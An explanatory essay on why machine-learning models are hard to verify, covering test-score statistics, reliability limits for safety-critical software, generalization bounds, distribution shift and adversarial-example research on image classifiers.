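# Why machine-learning models resist verification

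## Testing a model and verifying it

Verifying a machine-learning model means proving that it gives acceptable outputs on every input in some stated set. In ordinary practice, developers test the model instead. They run it on several thousand examples and report the percentage it gets right. That is usually enough for an app that sorts holiday photographs, but the percentage does not show what the model will do with an input that nobody sampled, or with one that an attacker picked because the model gets it wrong.

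A trained model is a function from inputs to outputs whose numerical parameters come from fitting examples rather than from a programmer. A specification is a precise statement of which outputs are acceptable for which inputs. Testing means running a system on chosen or sampled inputs and watching for failures. Verification means giving an argument, ideally a proof, that the system meets its specification on every input in a stated set.

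### A small image classifier

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of labelled photographs. It holds 60,000 colour images, each 32 pixels by 32, in ten classes that include airplane, automobile, ship and truck (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). Every pixel has red, green and blue values between 0 and 255, so an image is a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers.

Johnson (2022), in *Lecture 5*, part of a university course on computer vision, draws about the simplest neural network that could classify such images. It has 3,072 inputs, a middle layer of 100 "hidden units" and ten outputs, one score per class. Each hidden unit multiplies every pixel value by a weight, adds up the 3,072 products and adds one further number, the bias. A ReLU then acts on the sum: it leaves a positive number as it is and replaces a negative one with zero. Each class score is a weighted sum of the 100 results, plus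 a bias of its own, and the class with the highest score is the network's answer. In symbols:

f(x) = W₂ · max(0, W₁x + b₁) + b₂

Here x is the list of pixel values, W₁ and W₂ are the two tables of weights, and b₁ and b₂ are the biases. The weights and biases are the model's parameters, which total 307,200 + 100 + 1,000 + 10 = 308,310. Without the ReLU, the two rounds of weighted sums would amount to a single round with different weights, and the hidden layer would add nothing.

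Training sets the parameters, which start as arbitrary numbers. A program runs the network on labelled images and computes a loss, a number that measures how far the scores are from the labels. It then works out which way to move each parameter to lower the loss, shifts all of them slightly that way, and repeats. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 images for training. The other 10,000 are the test set, which developers hold back from training and use afterwards to estimate how often the model is right. The model's accuracy is the share of test images it classifies correctly. Krizhevsky's baseline, a somewhat more elaborate network, had a test error of 18%, or 11% when trained with extra, artificially varied images.

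### Why people call it a black box

All 308,310 of the model's numbers are in a file, and anyone who has the file can redo the arithmetic by hand, given enough time. The model is therefore not a "black box" in the usual sense of a device whose inside nobody can see.

The file doesn't state what any part of the network is for. A programmer who writes a conventional program gives each part a job, and a reviewer can check the parts one at a time against those jobs. In Johnson's network, every pixel affects every hidden unit, and every hidden unit affects every score. A single weight specifies only how strongly one pixel value affects one unit. A unit's 3,072 weights can be arranged as a picture, a sort of template for the images that activate the unit most. Johnson's slides show these templates, with the comment that most are not interpretable. Nobody designed a unit to detect fur or wings,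 so a reviewer has no intended job to check each unit against.

Size makes this worse, but even a very small network can be puzzling. Bollig's lecture notes, *Verification of Neural Networks* (2026), show two networks of identical shape, each with two inputs, three ReLUs, one output and 13 parameters. The weights of one are all 1, −1 or 0, and it computes max(x₁ − x₂, 0) + x₂, which is exactly the larger of its two inputs. The other has weights such as 0.33, −0.1 and 1.13, and Bollig remarks that it is less clear what it computes. He lists three of its outputs, which are 3.049 for (3, 2), 9.026 for (4, 9) and 92.79 for (4, 93).

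For the pair (−5, −3), the network outputs 0.07, but the maximum is −3. A tester who had only the three earlier results would probably say that the network computes the maximum to within 2%. The parameters show why it fails on this pair and how widely it fails. In its last step, the network multiplies three ReLU results by positive weights, adds them up and adds 0.07. A ReLU result is never negative, so the output is never below 0.07, and the network is wrong on every pair of negative numbers.

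That argument is a small example of verification. It covers infinitely many inputs and is based on the model's parameters, whereas the tester's conclusion was based on three runs. It was easy because the model has only 13 parameters and anyone can write down the specification "computes the maximum". An image classifier has far more parameters, and its correct behavior is hard to specify.

### What a sorting routine has and a classifier lacks

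Sorting is the usual example of a task with a clean specification. The output must be in order and contain the same items as the input. Bollig writes this as a single logical formula, requiring that for every input, each output value is at most as large as the next and some rearrangement of the outputs gives back the inputs. The formula determines whether the output is correct for any input, without describing how the sorting routine works.

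Even with such a specification, a proof can take a lot of work. TimSort, which Tim Peters developed in 2002, is the default sorting routine in Python, Java and Android, and so runs on billions of devices. It finds stretches of the list that are already in order, records their lengths and merges them. The design relies on the rule that each stretch must be longer than the next two together. This keeps the number of stretches small, so the routine can reserve very little memory for recording their lengths. In 2013 a group including de Gouw and de Boer, of the Dutch research centre CWI, tried to prove TimSort correct and failed because the routine contained an error. It checked the rule on only the last three stretches, which does not guarantee that the rule holds for the earlier ones. The researchers used this finding to construct an input that made the program crash. The error was already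 in the original Python version, and had gone unnoticed through years of very heavy use until the attempted proof.

The repair was to check the last four stretches. The proof for the repaired version took more than two million inference steps, thousands of which needed manual work. *OpenJDK's Java.utils.Collection.sort() Is Broken*, by de Gouw, Rot and colleagues (2015), reports a machine-checked proof that this particular bug is gone, but not a proof that the routine sorts. Full proofs do exist for serious sorting code. *Formally Verifying an Efficient Sorter*, by Beckert, Sanders and colleagues, presents one for a Java version of one of the fastest general-purpose sorting algorithms.

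The attempt to prove TimSort correct failed at a particular piece of code, whose job was to maintain a rule that a person had stated. The classifier's 308,310 parameters don't provide a stated rule or an identifiable part responsible for maintaining it.

Machine-learning models also have no specification comparable to the sentence about sorting. Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot (2018), in *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs*, describe machine learning as a way to approximate a mapping that a programmer would find difficult to describe in explicit code. Bollig similarly notes that it is extremely hard to state mathematically when an image shows a dog, and that anyone who could do so would probably not need the network. Labelled examples therefore take the place of a specification, but they are a poor substitute in borderline cases. Krizhevsky explains that "automobile"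 in CIFAR-10 covers sedans and SUVs, that "truck" covers only big trucks, and that neither class includes pickup trucks. Given a photograph of a pickup, the classifier still produces ten scores, one of which is the highest, but the examples don't establish whether any of the ten answers would be acceptable.

Researchers can write partial specifications, and most verification of networks concerns these. Bollig's list includes robustness (a small change to an image does not change its class), fairness (two loan applicants who differ only in a sensitive attribute get the same decision) and equivalence (a small network gives the same answers as the large one it will replace). These properties are precise enough to prove, but proving them does not show that a network's answers are correct, since a network that labels every image "frog" is also robust.

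### Two distinctions from 2017

In June 2017 Goodfellow and Papernot, in *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*, separated two questions that discussions of reliability tend to run together. One is whether engineers test a model or verify it. The other is which inputs they have in mind: naturally occurring ones, such as the photographs that a camera might deliver, or arbitrary ones, including inputs that somebody built to cause trouble. Combining the two gives four kinds of evidence, which in 2017 looked like this:

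| | Naturally occurring inputs | Arbitrary inputs, including an attacker's |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Accuracy on a test set; the standard practice | Accuracy on a test set after a known attack has altered the images |
| Verification | Statistical learning theory: a guarantee that the error rate is unlikely to exceed some threshold, often too cautious for engineers to use | Proof that the model's answer stays the same throughout a small neighbourhood of a given input; then in its infancy |

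Goodfellow and Papernot thought that the top left cell was enough for traditional applications, but that security needs the bottom right one. They summed up the state of the field by writing, "We should verify, but so far we only know how to test."

Goodfellow and Papernot's central argument is that testing gives only a lower bound on the number of inputs a model gets wrong. Engineers who try many inputs and find n failures know that at least n exist, and more testing can only raise that bound. Somebody who has to defend the model wants an upper bound, which would show that at most n failures exist, and no number of failures found will supply one. A test that finds no failures sounds the most reassuring but is the least informative, because it gives a lower bound of zero, which everyone knew before the test began. The model may be sound, or the testers may not have searched well. Goodfellow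 and Papernot give the example of a model that withstands one quick method of constructing bad inputs but fails against a slower, more thorough one.

This argument does not apply to ordinary accuracy figures as long as future inputs come from the same source as the test sample. In that case, a random sample allows an estimate of how often the model will err, with a margin of error on both sides. An attacker breaks this condition by choosing the inputs. If a model errs on one image in a million, a user who submits ordinary photographs will hardly ever notice, but an attacker needs to find only one such image and can then submit it every time.

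### Trying every input

A digital image has finitely many possible values, so in principle someone could test them all, and a test of every input is a proof. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, an essay on a remark by the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, makes this point about functions with a finite set of inputs. Dijkstra made the remark in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970), where he also calculated how long such a test would take. His university owned a computer with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit whole numbers. Testing all 2^54 possible multiplications, at some tens of microseconds each, would have taken more than 10,000 years.

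Dijkstra also explained why untested inputs matter. The multiplier would perform almost none of its possible multiplications in its working life, but its users needed all of them to be correct because nobody could predict which ones they would use.

The numbers are far worse for images. If each of the 3,072 values in one CIFAR-10 picture can move up or down by at most 2 steps on the scale from 0 to 255, which is less than 1% of the range, each value has five options (slightly fewer at the ends of the scale). The picture then has 5^3072 variants, or about 10^2147. A small CIFAR-10 classifier on a Stanford course website, with 7,000 parameters, takes about 10 milliseconds per image. At that speed, testing every variant of this one picture would take more than 10^2137 years, or more than 10^2128 years on a computer a billion times faster.

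Dijkstra concluded that engineers who treat a mechanism as a black box can only sample it, and that they can hope to demonstrate its correctness convincingly only by using its internal structure. He therefore advised programmers to structure their programs so that the demonstration stays manageable. Training, however, adjusts a model's parameters only to lower the loss, so a verifier has to work with whatever structure results.

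Three difficulties follow, and researchers in the field have largely worked on overcoming them. The first is sampling. A test score describes the inputs that somebody drew, and applying it to other inputs requires assumptions about where those come from. The second is brittleness. A model with high accuracy can change its answer when someone alters an image too slightly for a viewer to notice. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example. The failures that sampling misses may therefore be very close to inputs the model handled correctly. The third is the amount of computation a proof can require. Bollig shows that an algorithm can always determine, in principle, whether a ReLU network meets a specification built from linear inequalities. He also warns that networks can have millions of parameters, and that a verification method is of little use unless it scales to them.

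## What a test score can prove (before 2013)

If testers sample images at random from the conditions in which people will use a classifier, they can calculate how far its test score is likely to be from its true error rate. The calculation does not depend on how the model works, so it applies equally to a network with 308,310 parameters and one with a billion.

### The margin around a test score

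Let p be the true error rate of a fixed classifier, meaning the probability that it misclassifies a random image from the conditions of use. Nobody knows p. A tester picks n such images independently and finds that the classifier gets a share q of them wrong. Each image is like the toss of a biased coin that lands on "error" with probability p. An inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 limits how far q is likely to be from p:

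P(|q − p| ≥ t) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nt²)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for t gives the margin at 95% confidence, t = √(ln 40 / (2n)). For the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, t is 0.0136, or about 1.4 percentage points. Krizhevsky's better network got 11% of them wrong, so its true error lies between about 9.6% and 12.4%. "95% confidence" means that if many testers repeated the procedure with fresh images, at least 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate.

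Langford (2005) gives a proof in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*. It starts from Markov's inequality, by which a quantity that is never negative can reach ten times its average at most one time in ten. Applied directly to the number of errors, this gives only a weak limit, so the proof applies it to a quantity that grows exponentially as the observed number of errors moves away from the expected number. A large gap would put this quantity far above its average, so large gaps must be very rare. Because the images are independent, the average of the exponential quantity is a product of n equal factors, one per image, which is why the limit shrinks exponentially with n. Choosing the best rate of growth and simplifying gives exp(−2nt²) for a test error that is too low. The same argument works for one that is too high, hence the factor of 2.

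The resulting margin is somewhat wider than necessary. For a classifier with 38 errors in 100 trials, Langford gets an interval of 26% to 50% from the inequality and 30% to 47% from an exact calculation, both at 90% confidence. With either method, halving the margin takes four times as many images. *Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of an online textbook, notes that many popular test sets have about 10,000 examples, while thousands of papers a year emphasize improvements of one percentage point or less.

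The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The model is fixed before anyone uses the test images to choose or adjust it.
- The images are independent of one another. Ten thousand frames from one video would not qualify. Langford's own example is weather forecasting, where the assumption is reasonable only for well-separated days.
- The images come from the same distribution as those the model will meet in use, which means that each kind of image turns up with the same probability in both.
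- The labels are right, because the inequality concerns disagreement with the labels.

Langford says that all his results depend on independent sampling from the relevant distribution, which he treats as the one assumption that nobody can verify.

### When a test finds no failures

Many people calculate a margin of error by taking two standard deviations on either side of the measured error rate. Langford objects that this fails badly when the rate is near zero. If a model answers a hundred test questions, all correctly, the interval has zero width, which would mean the test had proved the model perfect.

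A model with failure rate p gets n independent inputs right in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. This probability falls to 5% when np equals ln 20, or about 3. A model with a failure rate above 3/n would therefore have less than about a 5% chance of passing, so if it passes, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is at most about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For example, after 10,000 correct answers in a row, the tester can be 95% confident that the model errs on at most about 3 inputs in 10,000.

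A model that errs on one image in a million would pass a test of 10,000 images 99 times in 100. A tester would need to see no errors on about three million images to rule out a failure rate that high.

### One failure in a billion hours

For a system that runs continuously, testers count hours instead of images. If failures arrive at a constant rate, the same calculation shows that a tester needs about 3 billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years on one machine, to be 95% confident that the rate is below one failure in 10⁹ hours.

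Civil transport aircraft are required to have fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, call this probably the most frequently quoted requirement for ultrahigh dependability. They cite an estimate that, even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. The official figure left out software faults, but Littlewood and Strigini thought it unreasonable to exempt software when engineers quantified every other risk.

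Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached the same conclusion at NASA. They took a target ten times stricter, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight, and calculated how long testers should expect to wait for one failure. The expected wait is 1.14 million years with one copy of the system, and still 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. Such systems were so expensive that testers could rarely run more than ten.

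Most of Butler and Finelli's paper deals with ways around the lack of test time. Programmers normally repair a program after each failure, so Butler and Finelli used data from six programs to examine whether the trend of improvement could substitute for the missing tests. In one program, the probability of failure per input was 0.98 after the first repair and less than 0.001 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs. But the later bugs rarely cause failures. Waiting for just the last bug that had to be fixed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. Littlewood and Strigini explain that testing tends to find the frequent bugs first, leaving the rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

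Redundancy does not remove the need for long tests. If three teams write the same program separately and the system takes a majority vote, it fails only when at least two versions fail together. If the failures were independent, three versions that each fail once in a million runs would produce a wrong majority about three times in a trillion runs. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs, and found far more joint failures than independence predicts. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that causes one version to fail is more likely to cause another to fail. The developers could try to measure how often the versions fail together, but that rate would also have to be tiny, so measuring it would take as long as the original test.

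Butler and Finelli acknowledge an exception to the argument. Testers can verify a very low failure rate for a system that handles few inputs in use, if they can run those inputs quickly in the laboratory. Image classifiers partly fit this description. At 10 milliseconds per image, one machine could work through three billion images in just under a year. Collecting three billion independent images with correct labels is harder. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a review of their argument after 20 years, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) describe the same shift in difficulty for ordinary software. Cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, so doubts about the test equipment and the method of checking answers became more important.

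### Evidence from outside the test

Engineers don't judge software by test runs alone. They also consider who wrote it, how it was developed, and how similar products have performed. Complex software has been very reliable in practice. Bell telephone switches in the United States, for example, reportedly stayed within a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990.

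Littlewood and Strigini examined this reply with Bayesian statistics, which combine an observer's earlier beliefs with new data. In a simple case of their formula, a system that has run for t₀ hours without failing will survive another t hours with probability

(b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t)

The number b represents the observer's prior confidence and has the same effect as hours of failure-free running before the test began. If b is zero, meaning no prior confidence, the observer has even odds of seeing the system run without failure for as long again as it already has. Even odds of a billion more hours would therefore require a billion hours of observation first. If the goal is even odds of a million hours and the budget allows a test of only 1,000, b must be 999,000, so nearly all of the final confidence comes from before the test.

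Such a prior needs its own evidence, and a good track record provides little. If a development method has produced n successful systems out of n, and the observer started with no opinion, the probability that the next will succeed is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 92%. This calculation assumes that the new product is similar to the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure that similarity for software.

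A proof of correctness would be stronger evidence, though proofs can contain mistakes, and they apply to a formal description of the program rather than to the program as it actually runs. In their 2011 review, Littlewood and Strigini treat proofs and careful practice as evidence that a program has no faults at all, and they call the probability of this its "probability of perfection". An engineer who is 90% sure that a program has no faults should be at least 90% sure that no software fault will cause a failure, however long the program runs. This reasoning is useful for short programs with exact specifications. It can't support the overall accuracy of a classifier that gets 11% of its test images wrong, because that classifier is already known to make errors, but it could apply to some narrower property of the same classifier.

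The point at which testing stops being useful depends on the system and on how much evidence people can feasibly collect. Littlewood and Strigini did not claim a universal limit, and in 2011 they complained that even sympathetic readers had attributed one to them. British nuclear guidelines of the early 1990s assumed that safety-critical software would fail at least once in 10,000 demands, and relied on separate safety mechanisms for any further reliability. By the rule of three, 30,000 independent trials without a failure would support that figure.

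### Guarantees from the training data alone

A test set uses up labelled examples that could have gone into training, and it can confirm that a model works only after the model has been trained. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, whose papers of the 1960s and 1970s founded much of statistical learning theory, looked for guarantees that need only the training examples.

Hoeffding's inequality does not apply directly to the training examples, because it assumes a model fixed in advance, and training chooses the model for its success on those examples. The standard remedy is to prove a margin that holds for every candidate model at once, so it also holds for whichever one training selects. If there are N candidates, the chance that at least one of them has a misleading score is at most N times the chance for a single model, and the margin becomes √(ln(40N) / 2n).

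Because N enters the formula through a logarithm, the margin grows little for moderate N. A developer who fixes 1,000 models in advance and tests them all on the same 10,000 images has a margin of 2.3 points instead of 1.4. But training selects from a much larger set. If a computer stores each of the 308,310 parameters in Johnson's small network as a 32-bit number, there are 2^9,865,920 possible networks. With CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, the formula guarantees that the true error exceeds the training error by at most 827 percentage points. Since no error rate can exceed 100%, this guarantee is worthless, and researchers call it "vacuous".

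Vapnik and Chervonenkis replaced the count of candidates with a measure now called the VC dimension, which is the largest number of points for which the candidates can produce every possible assignment of two labels. Straight lines in a plane can do this for three points but not for four, so their VC dimension is 3, even though there are infinitely many lines. For large neural networks, this measure is also far too big to be useful. These networks can learn random labels for large collections of images, so a guarantee that covers every such network must allow for one that has only memorised its training set. *Generalization in Classification* estimates that such guarantees would require perhaps trillions of examples for deep networks that in practice do well with thousands.

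Later researchers got useful bounds by giving the possible models different weights before seeing the data, an approach called PAC-Bayes. The margin is small if training ends in a region that already had a fair amount of weight, and the region can be large if small random changes to the parameters barely reduce accuracy. In 2001, John Langford and Rich Caruana used this idea to calculate informative bounds for networks with two hidden units. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, extended it to networks with millions of parameters trained on only tens of thousands of examples. Their guarantee is for a randomised network, whose parameters vary a little from one use to the next. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) gives bounds for the network as trained.

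For language models, the bounds are still very loose. A language model assigns a probability to every token, or piece of a word, that could come next in a text, and its loss is lower the more probability it gave to the token that did come next. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) measures a model's complexity by about 10,000 internal features instead of by its parameters. For GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model, the measured loss is 7.37 bits, which corresponds to a typical probability of 1 in 165 for the right token. The guaranteed upper bound is 14.84 bits, or about 1 in 29,000, which is only slightly better than the 1 in 50,000 from guessing evenly among all tokens. That bound required 200,000 calibration samples, and with 32,000 it was worse than guessing. The larger Gemma-2B did better, with a bound of 13.60 bits against 17.97 for guessing.

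The formula above can also be applied to a developer's choice of instructions, or prompt, while the model stays fixed. There are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, which gives a margin of 33 points with 1,000 examples and more than 100 points with 100 examples. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) addresses the small-sample case by giving some prompts more weight in advance. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) covers models trained on tasks whose answers can be checked automatically.

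These bounds may help explain why large networks work on new data at all, but a fresh test set of 10,000 examples is usually much better evidence about one particular model. Both kinds of guarantee assume that future inputs come from the same distribution as the examples.

### When the inputs change

In practice, developers reuse the same public test sets for years and keep the ideas that raise the score. The models are no longer fixed in advance, so the margins above may not hold. Many people expected this reuse to have inflated published accuracies.

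In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and for ImageNet, a much larger image collection, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Sampling error cannot explain most of this drop, since the margin of error is about 3 points for the 2,000 new CIFAR-10 images and 1.4 for the 10,000 new ImageNet images.

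Overuse of the old test sets does not seem to be the main cause either. It should have made the newest models lose the most, because their developers had the longest time to adapt to the old images. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) notes that the models that did better on the old test set also did better on the new one, and that a new test set for handwritten digits showed no overfitting. A likely reason is the similarity mentioned in its title. If the models resemble one another, testing many of them gives fewer independent chances of a lucky score.

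Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, even though the researchers had worked hard to avoid any difference. This is a mild case of distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a model was tested on and those it meets in use. A hospital that buys a new scanner should probably expect a larger shift. The old test scores could be accurate for the old distribution and still be wrong by ten points for the new one.

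Test scores can also fail to show which model is best, because models with similar scores can perform differently on new kinds of data. For *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour and colleagues (2020) trained the same network on the same data several times, changing only the random numbers used in training. The models had nearly equal test scores, but their results differed much more on inputs unlike the training data, such as distorted photographs or retinal images from a type of camera not in the training set. The paper calls this underspecification: many different models fit the training data and score about equally well on the test, and which one the developer gets depends on chance. More test images from the same source would not help the developer choose between them.

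*The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) still lists two problems among the main criticisms of standard evaluation. One is that test results transfer poorly to the real world, and the other is that researchers fit their models to quirks of the test data. The 2019 results support the first criticism better than the second, at least for image classifiers.

Even without any shift, a good average can hide inputs on which a model nearly always fails. In *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models*, Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019) describe programs that were trained to find a goal in three-dimensional mazes and matched human performance on average. Random sampling almost never found a maze with a high probability of failure, but a search designed to find such mazes did. The programs still failed after the researchers removed many of the walls,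 which left mazes that looked very easy.

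## Small input changes that overturn correct answers (2013 to 2016)

For image classifiers, the failures that random sampling misses turned out to exist right next to the images that the classifiers get right. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found them by calculation. They took an image x that a network classified correctly, picked a wrong label l, and looked for the smallest change r that would make the network answer l:

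minimise ‖r‖ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel value of x + r between 0 and 1

Here ‖r‖ is the length of the change, the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values. Finding the exact minimum is hard when the model is a neural network, so they used a search that approximates it. Unlike training, the search keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the pixels to lower the loss for the wrong label, with a penalty for large changes. Repeating the search with different penalties gives a small change that makes the network choose the wrong label.

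The networks ranged from small classifiers of handwritten digits to AlexNet, a well-known ImageNet classifier, and a network with about a billion parameters trained on images from YouTube. The search succeeded on every image tested. The paper includes a random selection of altered photographs, all of which AlexNet labelled "ostrich". The average change was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 255 steps in a digital image.

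One digit classifier, a network with two hidden layers of 100 units, had a test error of 1.64%. Deliberately altering its training images by an average of 0.058 per pixel made it misclassify all of them. Random noise nearly twice as large, at 0.1, gave an error rate of 0%. Even with noise of size 1, which made the digits hardly readable, the network still classified about half of them correctly.

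Before this result, researchers had debated whether deep networks could give sensible answers far from any training example. But they had assumed, usually without saying so, that a network that does well on test images would also do well on slightly altered versions of them. The result showed that this assumption was wrong. Test scores had never supported it, because they measure performance only on the test images themselves.

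Szegedy and colleagues also calculated an upper limit on how much each layer of AlexNet could amplify a change in its input. The limits for the eight layers with adjustable weights range from 2.75 to 11, and multiplying them gives a limit of about 790,000 for the whole network. A limit that large doesn't prove that adversarial examples exist, though a small enough one would have ruled them out.

### Many small changes with the right signs

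*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argues that small changes to many inputs can add up to a large change in a model's output. Suppose a model's score is a weighted sum of its inputs, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, and an attacker may change each input by at most ε. The attacker can raise the score by adding ε to every input with a positive weight and subtracting ε from every input with a negative weight. If the weights have average size m, the score rises by ε·m·n, so the total effect grows with the number of inputs even though the limit on each change stays the same.

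A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs. If some weights are 0.01 and the rest are -0.01, and each input changes by 2/255, or about 0.0078, then each input moves the score up or down by about 0.000078.

- If the signs of the changes are random, most of the movements cancel. The typical shift is √3072 × 0.000078, or about 0.004.
- If the attacker chooses the signs to match the weights, nothing cancels. The shift is 3072 × 0.000078, or about 0.24.

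The chosen signs have about 55 times (the square root of 3,072) the effect of random ones. If the score for a correctly classified image is 0.1 above the threshold, the attacker easily overturns the answer, while a typical random change covers only 4% of the distance. Running more random tests would hardly help, because another form of Hoeffding's inequality shows that fewer than one random pattern in four million reaches even a tenth of the attacker's shift, and fewer than one in 10¹⁶⁶ reaches half of it. Tests with random noise therefore miss the changes an attacker finds, even when the noise and the attack change each pixel by the same amount.

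Neural networks are not weighted sums, but a ReLU network behaves like one as long as no ReLU switches between zero and positive. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that common networks are close enough to linear for the same trick to work, partly because designers choose nearly linear parts to make training easier. The resulting attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes one step:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

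J is the loss of a model with parameters θ on image x with correct label y. The gradient ∇ₓJ lists how fast the loss rises as each pixel value increases. The sign function keeps only the direction for each pixel, and every pixel then moves by ε in the direction that raises the loss. Computing the gradient takes about as much computation as one training step, so the method needs far less than the 2013 search.

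On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues set ε to a quarter of the range from white to black, a visible change that still leaves the digits readable. One network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. A similar network for CIFAR-10 got 87% wrong in a comparable test. The error rate of a purely linear model that separated 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%, so the problem does not depend on depth or nonlinearity. After training on images with random noise of the same size, the MNIST network still misclassified at least 86% of the attacked images.

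### Attackers who cannot see the parameters

The gradient formula requires the model's parameters, which a company can keep secret. However, an attacker can compute the change on one model and use it against another, an effect called transfer. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves and trained networks on each. The smallest changes that fooled a network trained on the first half raised the error of one trained on the second half only to 5.9%, compared with 2.4% for random noise of similar size. When the researchers enlarged the changes to an average of 0.1 per pixel, the error rose to 43%, while noise of that size gave only 2.7%. This showed that the failures were not just accidents of one training set.

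Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, used transfer to attack models they could access only through the internet. They assumed that the attacker sees only the label the model gives each submitted image. The attacker starts with very few images, for instance ten of each digit, has the target label them, and trains a substitute model on those labels. The attacker then creates new images by moving the old ones in directions that change the substitute's output, has the target label those, and trains the substitute again. After several rounds, the substitute's class boundaries resemble the target's. Because the attacker has all the substitute's parameters, the attacker can compute adversarial examples on it and submit them to the target.

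They tried this on models that three commercial services had trained for them without disclosing the parameters. MetaMind's model misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples, Amazon's 96.19% and Google's 88.94%. The number and size of the substitute's layers made relatively little difference. The substitute also doesn't have to be the same type of model as the target. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports that both neural networks and logistic regression, a simple linear method, could serve as substitutes for every kind of model in the study except decision trees. Hiding the parameters therefore makes the attack harder but does not remove the failures.

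### Printed images and cameras

All these attackers could submit exact pixel values. A robot or a car gets its images through a camera, and it seemed possible that printing, lighting and the lens would wipe out such small changes. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio tested this with an office printer and a mobile phone in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016). They altered ImageNet photographs to fool the Inception v3 classifier, printed them, photographed the pages by hand, cropped the pictures automatically and gave them to the same classifier. They computed the changes with the fast gradient sign method and with slower methods that take many small steps. One of the slower methods aims for the class to which the classifier gives the lowest probability. Each row of the table gives the accuracy for about 100 randomly chosen images.

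| Attack and largest pixel change | Altered image as a file | Altered image, printed and photographed | Unaltered image, printed and photographed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast method, 16 of 255 steps | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% |
| Fast method, 2 steps | 35.3% | 54.5% | 65.7% |
| Least-likely class, 16 steps | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% |
| Least-likely class, 2 steps | 20.6% | 68.6% | 71.6% |

With 100 images, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points, so the 43-point drop in the first row is far too large to be chance. The other rows are less alarming. The attack that reduced accuracy most on the digital files lost most of its effect when the images were printed and photographed, probably because it depends on exact combinations of pixel values. Kurakin and colleagues had not accounted for the printer or the camera, and they expected attackers who did to succeed more often.

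The test also favored the attacker because the photographers used normal indoor light and pointed the camera roughly straight at the page. A camera in a moving car records a road sign from many angles and distances, and a pattern that works in one frame may fail in the next. Distance probably matters most for fine patterns, since a distant sign covers few pixels and its details blur together. In separate tests by Kurakin and colleagues, blur, noise and image compression undid up to 80% or 90% of the changes from the slower methods, but adjusting brightness and contrast had little effect.

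Later researchers included conditions such as angle and distance in the calculation. According to the survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023), one group optimised its changes over many simulated transformations, then photographed the prints every 15 degrees from −60 to 60. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeats the 2016 set-up with a newer phone and reports a more reassuring result, that printing destroyed changes computed only for the digital file. But when the attack also took account of how the classifier responded to printed and photographed images, accuracy fell to zero in many cases. The objection about angle and distance was fair to the first experiments, but some attackers have since partly overcome the difficulty. A misread sign also need not cause an accident, because, as *Making Machine Learning Robust Against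 Adversarial Inputs* points out, a car may have other safeguards, such as a map of known stop signs.

### Accuracy and security

Accuracy is an average over randomly sampled images. A classifier f is secure at an image x with correct label y if f(x + δ) = y for every change δ the attacker can make. A single such change that causes a wrong answer means f is not secure at x, but its effect on accuracy can be too small to measure.

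A CIFAR-10 picture has roughly 10²¹⁴⁷ variants in which no value moves by more than 2 steps. Suppose a classifier gets only one in 10²⁰⁰⁰ of them wrong. Random testing will never find one of these errors, even though there are 10¹⁴⁷ of them. Their rarity would protect the classifier if attackers also had to guess at random, but attackers can use the gradient to guide their search. The digit network of 2013 was 98.36% accurate on test images, yet the search found a failure close to every training image.

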